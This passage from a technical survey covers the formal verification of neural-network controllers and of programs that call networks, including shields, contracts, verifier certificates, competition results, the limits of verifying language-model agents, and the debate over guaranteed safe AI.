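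Low intervention rates like those in Particle World are encouraging because the network still chooses most actions. The published tables for REVEL and SPICE don't include these rates, so it is unclear how much of their performance comes from the network rather than the replacement actions.

Anderson also tried SPICE on a larger task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems. The symbolic model was so inaccurate that SPICE found no safe action from any starting state. He then developed MSSC, which uses neural networks for the model, the monitor and the fallback. MSSC learned an accurate model on this task, and it had fewer violations than SPICE on three of four smaller tasks. Once its shield was in place, it had four violations across those four tasks. But MSSC has no formal proof of safety, and getting one would again require verifying neural networks.

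## Verifying programs that call neural networks

A shield can override the actions that a network proposes. In other systems, a program controls the system and calls a network for a particular task, such as recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. A safety proof then has to cover the program's code as well as the network.

### A contract between program and network

Engineers can divide this proof with a contract, which is a condition on the network's outputs that the program relies on. The proof then has two parts:

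- The network meets the contract for every input in a stated range.
- The program is correct with any component that meets the contract.

The second part doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining if the new network also meets the contract.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, give an example in which a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. From the current reading x and the previous reading y, a network computes a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The contract is

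|c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

The limit of 1.25 follows from the equations of motion, which give

next position = (c + 2x − y) − 2e + e′ + w,

where e and e′ are the errors in the current and previous readings and w is the next change in wind speed. The four terms are at most 1.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1 in size. The car therefore stays less than 3 metres from the centre, the next reading is within 3.25, and the contract applies again. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person writes a proof and the computer checks each step.

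This contract makes the neural proof much easier because the network only has to satisfy a single-step property with two inputs, while the safety requirement covers any number of steps. However, someone had to find the argument that reduces the requirement to this property. The contract also nearly determines the controller, because c must stay within 1.25 of y − 2x. The formula c = y − 2x satisfies the contract, so this task doesn't need a network.

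A contract can also be stricter than necessary. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, presents a toy example in which a car following another must keep a gap larger than its stopping distance. Her contract requires the network to brake fully in every state where the gap is large enough, so the car would brake even with an empty road ahead. A more useful contract would require braking only when the gap gets close to the stopping distance, but the proof about the program would have to cover normal driving too.

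### From metres to network inputs

The wind contract is in metres, but the network receives scaled readings. The program converts x to a = (x + 4)/8 and y to b = (y + 4)/8. In these units the contract becomes

|c + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25 whenever a and b are both between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

A car expert could check the first version but would struggle with the second. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the two versions. Engineers usually write the property separately for training, the network verifier and the theorem prover, and have to judge informally whether the three versions agree.

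With Vehicle, the user writes the property once, in metres, along with the scaling formula. The compiler turns it into a training loss and a query for the exact verifier Marabou. If Marabou proves the property, Vehicle exports the result to Agda for use in the proof about the program. This makes the specification precise, but Marabou still solves the same problem. The training loss may help the network satisfy the property, but Komendantskaya notes that researchers have no fully satisfactory way to express "for every input" in such a loss.

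The gap is wider for camera images, which have no such formula. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements concern objects and distances, not pixels. They recommend contracts that state the conditions under which a perception network should work, such as sensor quality, and let it report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. If a contract rests on a statistical estimate of the network's error, the proof about the program is only as reliable as that estimate.

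### Checking the verifier's answer

In proof-carrying code, a program comes with a machine-checkable proof of its properties. Komendantskaya proposes extending this to programs that contain neural networks. One obstacle is that network verifiers can have bugs and make rounding errors, so a claimed proof may be wrong.

A verifier can produce a certificate that a much simpler program checks. Marabou's certificates use the Farkas lemma. If a set of linear constraints has no solution, then some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. For example, adding x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1 gives x + y ≤ 2, which contradicts x + y ≥ 3. Marabou splits the problem into cases by whether each ReLU is on or off, so the full certificate is a tree of cases with a contradiction for each.

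Isac and colleagues wrote the first checker for these certificates in C++, but the checker could itself contain errors. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote one in the theorem prover Imandra, with exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. Using a verified checker makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't make the original proof easier to find.

### Behaviour trees and tabulated networks

Robot engineers often write the decision-making program as a behaviour tree, which runs from its root at regular intervals called ticks. Its leaves check conditions or perform actions. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, and a selector node runs them in order until one succeeds. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) presented trees in which some leaves call a neural network.

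*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can verify these trees without bounding the network. In its table mode, every network input must be an integer within fixed limits. The tool runs the network on every combination of inputs and stores the chosen actions in a table. The model checker nuXmv then examines the tree, the table and a model of the environment together. The table reproduces the network's choices exactly, so the analysis does not approximate the network.

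In the test, a drone flies to a series of goals on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. The network receives the coordinates of the drone and the goal and outputs one of four directions or no movement. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, and its four inputs give a table of 10,000 rows. Serbinowska and colleagues compared two such networks, which were 100% and 99.95% accurate on the training data.

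Translating each model took about 0.55 seconds. For both networks, nuXmv proved in under a second that the drone never enters an obstacle. With the more accurate network, nuXmv took another 9 seconds to prove that the drone eventually reaches every goal that isn't inside an obstacle. With the other network, it took 33 seconds to find a case where the drone stops on the way and never moves again. One wrong row can cause this, because if the network outputs no movement, its inputs are the same at the next tick, so it repeats that output forever.

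As with any grid, the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

| Network inputs | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| Drone and goal on a 10 × 10 grid | 10,000 |
| Drone and goal on a 20 × 20 grid | 160,000 |
| Drone and goal on a 100 × 100 grid | 100 million |
| Drone, goal and one moving obstacle on a 10 × 10 grid | 1 million |
| A black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels | about 10²³⁶ |

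A larger network takes longer to run on each row but doesn't add rows. BehaVerify also has modes that encode the network's layers as formulas, for larger or continuous inputs, but the experiments used only table mode.

Table mode can eliminate the neural proof because the inputs are bounded integers, as in controllers that take one action per cell. These bounded inputs, not the behaviour tree, make the network easy to verify. The proof covers only the grid model, so it does not apply to a drone that flies between grid points.

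The tree itself can contain errors. In a drone example without a network, nuXmv found that a low-battery event could hide a later critical one, so the drone failed to land. Verifying a large tree also requires an efficient encoding. When nuXmv treated each visit to a node as a separate step, a tree with 263 nodes took 53 seconds to verify. Treating a whole tick as one step reduced this to 0.11 seconds, and a tree with 2,055 nodes took 2.2 seconds.

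### Analysing the program and network together

A contract can be hard to write in advance if the program calls the network in a loop, because the network's inputs then depend on its earlier outputs. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by alternating between two analysers. The program analyser computes which inputs can reach the network, the network analyser bounds the outputs for those inputs, and the program analyser continues with those bounds.

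The experiments used Racetrack, in which a car on a grid map has to reach a goal within 50 steps without hitting an obstacle. The program has about 400 lines of C, and the network it calls has 14 inputs, 9 outputs and 64 ReLUs in each hidden layer. In the main experiment, random noise could cancel the car's acceleration at any step unless an obstacle was within three cells.

Without the network analyser, the program analyser had to assume the network could return any action, and couldn't rule out a crash from any starting cell. Together, the two analysers proved that the car always reaches the goal from 216 of the 233 possible starting cells on the smallest map, and from 455 and 499 cells on two larger maps. A different network analyser gave similar results.

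The analysers also have to exchange sets in a sufficiently precise form. Suppose the actions are numbered 0 to 7 and the network can choose only 1 or 7. A single interval, [1, 7], would add five actions that the network never chooses, and one of them might lead to a crash. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can keep the two values separate.

The program makes each neural proof easier by limiting the inputs that the network analyser has to cover, but the whole analysis still took 12 to 19 minutes per starting cell on average. Analysing the network took only 16% to 30% of that time, so a network that is easier to bound would reduce the total only modestly unless it also left the program analyser with fewer cases.

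Adding a safety check to the program made the proof take longer. In one version, the program calls the network three more times to predict whether there will be a crash, and reverses the acceleration if so. With a moderately well-trained network, this increased the average time per starting cell from 28 to 107 minutes. The analysers proved some additional cells safe but failed on a few that they had proved safe with a shorter look-ahead.

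### Passing bounds through a logical rule

Some programs combine a network's outputs using probabilistic logic. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving rule that a car must brake if there is a red light or another car in front. One network estimates the probabilities of a red light and a car in front, and another estimates the probabilities of braking and accelerating.

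Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating. The system obeys the rule if it brakes, or if it accelerates when there is no red light and no car in front. The probability of this is 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.724.

To verify the system, Manginas and colleagues first convert the rule into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications. They attach this circuit to the networks and pass interval bounds from the image through to the final probability. If each of the four probabilities can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the bounds are

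- at least 0.6 + 0.2 · 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.606, and
- at most 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.86.

The lower bound is above the 0.5 threshold that Manginas and colleagues use, so the result is robust. The true range is narrower, from 0.612 to 0.83, because the probabilities of braking and accelerating always add to 1. Interval arithmetic does not track this constraint, even though it processes the networks and the rule in one pass. They suggest tighter methods as future work.

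Computing exact bounds for the circuit can require checking every combination of the network outputs' lowest and highest values. Four outputs give 16 combinations, and each additional output doubles the number. Manginas and colleagues measured what the faster method loses by comparing it with a hybrid that uses intervals for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. Their test system reads several handwritten digits and adds them up. The table shows the share of cases proved robust when each pixel can change by 0.001.

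| Number of digits | Intervals throughout | Exact solver for the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The interval method finished all 15 experiments, which used two to six digits and three sizes of perturbation. At the largest perturbation, the hybrid verified no cases with five or six digits within 72 hours. Marabou couldn't process the whole system, and it took 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone. The experiments therefore show that approximating the circuit loses little precision on this task, but they don't show how close the bounds are to exact ones for the whole system.

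On real dashcam images, verification took about 0.09 seconds per image. The system was provably robust on 82.6% of the test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.0001, but on only 6.2% at 0.0005 and on none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these changes is about a quarter of one brightness step. The networks had standard training, and Manginas and colleagues expect certified training to make larger perturbations verifiable.

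The rule makes the specification precise, but the proof still has to bound both networks, and now the circuit too. The specification only compares the two networks' outputs with each other and doesn't check the car's action against the real road, so the system still satisfies the rule if one network misses a red light and the other accelerates.

### Several agents with neural perception

When there are several agents, a program's correctness also depends on what the other agents do. Manginas and colleagues describe earlier work by Akintunde, Lomuscio and others (2020) on agents that perceive with a neural network and choose actions by explicit rules. The requirements are written in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can achieve whatever the others do. The method encodes the networks, rules and requirement as a mixed-integer program. This gives exact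 answers, but Manginas and colleagues argue that mixed-integer solvers don't scale to large networks or inputs.

*Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes a method that computes a strategy for the agents instead of checking an existing one. A network converts the continuous state of the environment into one of a few percepts, such as a parking car's estimated grid cell. The method works backwards through the network to find each percept's pre-image, the set of all states that produce it. Suppose the true boundary between two cells is at 1 metre, but the network switches at 1.1 metres. The pre-image of the first cell then extends to 1.1 metres, so the analysis accounts for the network's error.

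Once the method has these regions, it no longer uses the network. It divides the regions further as it calculates the best strategy for each. In one example, a vehicle tries to avoid a pedestrian who may step into the road. The vehicle knows only its own speed and the network's estimate of the pedestrian's intention. The analysis assumes that the pedestrian knows everything and acts in the worst possible way.

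The percepts make the strategy easier to compute, but computing the regions requires proving properties of the neural network. An exact pre-image can require up to 2ⁿ pieces for n undecided ReLUs. The examples also have few continuous variables. In the pedestrian example, the environment consists of two successive positions (four numbers), not the video from which the training data came.

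## What a certificate covers, and how large the verified systems are

Most systems with verified neural controllers are small. Two annual competitions are a good guide to their size, because each runs all its tools on the same networks and properties. VNN-COMP tests verifiers on networks alone. The neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that analyse continuous systems, tests them on closed loops.

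### Controllers in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 scored benchmarks with 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The table shows four benchmarks related to control, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What the networks compute | Inputs | Parameters | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
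| Cersyve | Certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov condition for a planar quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 |
| LinearizeNN | Control of a taxiing aircraft from generated images | 4 | 203,000 | 60 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, but its properties cover small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel, whereas a Lyapunov condition has to hold across a region of states. Each LSNC-ReLU instance covers only a randomly chosen ring between two levels of V, so solving one instance doesn't prove that the quadrotor is stable.

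The competition scores don't give solve rates either. A tool earns ten points for each correct proof or counterexample, and the organisers then scale the points so the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. α,β-CROWN came first overall, but a tool can score 100 on a benchmark and still leave many instances unsolved.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for writing properties, may bring the competition closer to control problems. Unlike the previous version, it allows a property to refer to the same network several times, which is necessary for properties that span several control steps.

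### Closed loops in ARCH-COMP

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 tasks with two to twelve state variables. Four tools took part, and the table shows results for one of them, CORA, on seven of the tasks.

| Task (state variables) | Hidden layers × units | Control steps | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 5 × 20 | 50 | Proved in 3.2 s |
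| Cart with rotating weight (4) | 3 × 20 | 10 | Proved in 2.4 s and 4.7 s (two networks) |
| Unicycle (4) | 1 × 500 | 50 | Proved in 8.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body (6) | 3 × 64 | 30 | Proved in 5.2 s |
| 3D quadrotor (12) | 3 × 64 | 50 | Proved in 33 s |
| Navigation (4) | 2 × 64 | 30 | Proved in 412 s (standard training) and 2.3 s (set-based) |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | 2 × 256 | 40 | Unknown after 95 s |

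The 12 tasks contain 23 instances. CORA proved the property in 14, found a violation in 7 and left 2 open. The share of instances settled is high, but CORA's developers tuned its settings for every task, and the tasks were the same as the year before. Instances with a new controller could be harder to settle.

The number of state variables can also make a proof look broader than it is. The quadrotor has twelve, but its three angles and three rotation rates start at exactly zero, so only six variables differ between starting states. In the attitude task, each variable starts within a range only 0.01 wide. On the cart-pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting region to 40% of its original width on each of four axes, which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

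The docking task has a much larger starting region, 36 metres wide in each direction. Simulated runs looked stable, but the sets CORA computed grew so quickly that it could not prove the speed limit held for even 40 seconds. Kresse and colleagues had earlier certified controllers for a docking task by using one action per cell, so the type of controller can matter more than the number of state variables.

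Some tools prove something slightly different from the stated property. In the vertical collision-avoidance task, the aircraft must stay apart whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. CORA checked only two rules for the pilot, always choosing the middle acceleration and always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer. Another tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its action continuously, although in the task it holds each action for a short time.

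Marzari and colleagues conclude that multi-step verification of reinforcement-learning policies still lacks standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP only partly fills this gap, because its tasks have known equations of motion and many of its controllers learned by imitating a conventional controller. Sasaki and colleagues also say they don't aim to rank the tools. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the remaining difficulties as scale, the limited range of properties that network verifiers can express, and the lack of correct and useful models of the environment.

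### When the real system differs from the model

A proof about a closed loop applies to the equations in the model. Suppose the pendulum's motor delivers less torque than the controller commands. With u = −2θ − 2ω, the function V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² still falls at every step if the motor delivers 80% to 100% of the commanded torque. At 70%, V rises from some states, so the proof fails even though the pendulum still returns to upright. Below 50%, the correction is weaker than gravity and the pendulum falls.

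A proof can allow for such errors if their maximum size is known. Junnarkar and colleagues' pendulum proof, for example, covers torque errors of up to 25%. But Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face disturbances and change over time.

Few experiments have tested certified controllers on hardware. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) compared verification results with the behaviour of a real F1/10 car. Verification correlated strongly with safe driving in surroundings similar to the modelled ones, but the real laser scanner had patterns of faulty readings. The verifiers could handle about 40 laser rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

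Lechner and colleagues' wheeled robot completed fewer test scenarios with certified networks than with the standard network. Shen and Chou's planner worked on a real robot arm, but its guarantees applied only to a learned model.

Perception adds another assumption. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, an image generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces a runway image for the controller. This reduces the verifier's input from a whole image to four numbers, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It wouldn't cover a wet taxiway with glare if the generator never produces one.

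Conditions can also change in ways the property leaves out. ARCH-COMP's cruise-control proof covers a single manoeuvre, in which the car in front starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and brakes for five seconds with a fixed braking command of 2 m/s². It doesn't cover harder braking or another car cutting in. Manganaris and colleagues point out that learned policies often generalise poorly outside their training conditions, so good behaviour in the proved case is weak evidence of good behaviour in other cases.

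### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The two-ReLU network from the first section, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), should output 1 for every positive x. In 32-bit arithmetic it outputs 0 at x = 100 million, because x + 1 rounds back to x. Controllers rarely receive such extreme inputs, but much smaller rounding errors can matter when a property holds by only a small margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that changed an image classifier's answer even though an exact verifier had certified that no such inputs existed.

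Rounding also makes it hard to judge a verifier's answer. In earlier years, the VNN-COMP organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result didn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output contains rounding errors too.

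Verification code can also contain mistakes. In one documented case, an error in Wu and colleagues' code for verifying a controller left about 47% of the search box unchecked. In VNN-COMP 2026, a late bug made the tool Agate return invalid counterexamples. Another tool, SobolBox, can report a property as proved based on sampled outputs, and its developer states that these results are unsound.

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, enough to cancel 15 correct ones. But the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. That is unlikely in some benchmarks, such as the vision-transformer benchmark, which leaves out most of the cases with a known counterexample. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, is specifically for testing the verifiers.

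These checks are becoming more important as AI systems write verification software. Wehbe and Bak built vibecheck, which came second in the competition, in two months with an AI coding assistant. A high place is evidence that a tool rarely gives an answer that others can refute, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct. Certificates that a small, separately verified program can check, like those for Marabou, provide stronger evidence.

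### What researchers have proved about language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, chooses an action such as a move or a call to another program, and reads the result. If the environment is small, a model checker can check every state the agent can reach.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) did this for grid worlds in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their tool describes each reachable state in a prompt, converts the language model's reply into an action, and adds the states that action can lead to. The model checker Storm then checks the safety requirement on the resulting finite system. The agent has no memory and uses a fixed random seed, so it always gives the same reply in the same state.

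As with the tabulated networks in behaviour trees, the proof doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it covers only the prompts the tool tried. A reworded prompt or a new version of the language model could lead to different actions, so either would require a new proof.

In Gross's later experiments, language models wrote the weights of small networks instead of choosing actions. In all 18 runs, the network satisfied its requirement with the highest probability any policy could achieve. Four of six networks written for two transport jobs also completed three jobs with probability 1. The proofs of these results cover the small networks, not the language models that wrote them.

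For larger tasks, a program can check each action, like a shield. Suppose a language model agent pays invoices and a program blocks every payment above $1,000. If all payments go through this program, none can exceed the limit, whatever the model outputs. The agent could still make ten payments of $1,000, so limiting total spending requires a separate rule that tracks how much has been spent.

Not every system described as verified includes such a check. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) translates accounting rules into a formal language that a solver can read, then puts the rules in a financial agent's prompt as guidance. No solver checks the answers. The agent reached 94.7% factual correctness, 4.3 percentage points more than without the rules. This gain is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer follows the rules.

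*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a program to judge whether conversations and agents' actions comply with a written policy. Small language models answer narrow questions, and ordinary code combines their answers. With a refund policy, for example, the code could count refunds exactly, while a language model would decide whether a message contains a manager's approval. The program's verdicts varied much less across repeated runs than those of large reasoning models. During development, other language models search for cases where the program departs from the policy, much as CEGIS searches for counterexamples. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that this gives up formal guarantees, because the language model that labels these cases isn't a sound verifier.

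### Why attention and long histories are hard to verify

None of these results proves a general property of a large language model, such as that no prompt can make it give dangerous instructions. Zheng and colleagues write that the networks are too large for current methods to prove such properties, and that many of the desired properties are hard to specify formally.

The structure of these networks makes the problem worse. Language models are usually transformers, which use attention. An attention layer gives each token (a word or part of a word) a score, then uses exponentials to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of values computed from the tokens. The weights and values both depend on the input, so the layer multiplies uncertain quantities. Marzari and colleagues point out that attention breaks the common verifier assumption that a network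 consists of linear pieces.

For example, suppose two tokens each have a value of 1 and a score between −1 and 1. The output is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. But each weight can lie anywhere between 0.12 and 0.88, so interval arithmetic gives an output between 0.24 and 1.76. With 100 tokens, the bounds widen to 0.14 and 6.9. Tighter methods can track some of the connections between the weights, but they require more computation.

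The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately kept the networks small and replaced one type of layer with another that is easier to verify. The properties cover changes of one brightness step per pixel, and the networks correctly label only about 60% of unaltered images.

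Memory also increases the number of cases to check. Checking an agent without memory in a world with 1,000 states takes at most 1,000 queries. If the agent remembers everything and can receive four different observations at each step, there are about a million possible histories after ten steps and a trillion after twenty. Instead of checking each history, a verifier can enclose all possible memories in one set, as it does with physical states. For recurrent networks, Marzari and colleagues warn that such a set may include memories that no real history could produce, which can lead to false counterexamples.

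### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using formal guarantees for advanced AI systems despite these difficulties. Their approach needs three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

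For the pendulum, these are the equations of motion, the 0.5-radian limit on the lean, and the program that checks the barrier function. The argument for the approach is that tests can miss rare but serious failures, whereas a proof covers every case in the model. The approach doesn't necessarily require analyzing the AI system's weights, because the system could propose a plan or a controller along with a proof that a simpler program could check.

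In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world. He argues that adequate models and sufficiently precise measurements are not available for the threats that matter most. Some properties are also hard to specify. An engineer can require two aircraft to stay 100 feet apart, but nobody has a formula for whether a piece of advice will harm its reader.

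Ammann (2025) answers such criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One reply is that a useful world model doesn't have to be complete. It can cover a single application and allow for uncertainty, and the guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than a claim of absolute safety.

The experiments on controllers support this reply for narrow physical tasks, where engineers know the main equations and can bound the errors, but they support it much less for open-ended agents. A cautious model still has to include the events that matter, so someone has to know what those events are. A more cautious model also rules out more actions. The shield that allows for wet roads brakes earlier on dry ones, and a model that allows for almost any human reaction might leave an agent with no action that it can prove safe.

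Zheng and colleagues recommend a narrower use of formal methods. They would keep large language models out of direct control of physical systems and reserve proofs for components whose correct behaviour engineers can specify and check independently. Testing and run-time monitors would cover the rest. Language models could help draft specifications, which other tools would check for contradictions and compare with the system's requirements and observed behaviour. These checks are less likely to reveal a danger that nobody has foreseen and that has not yet occurred.
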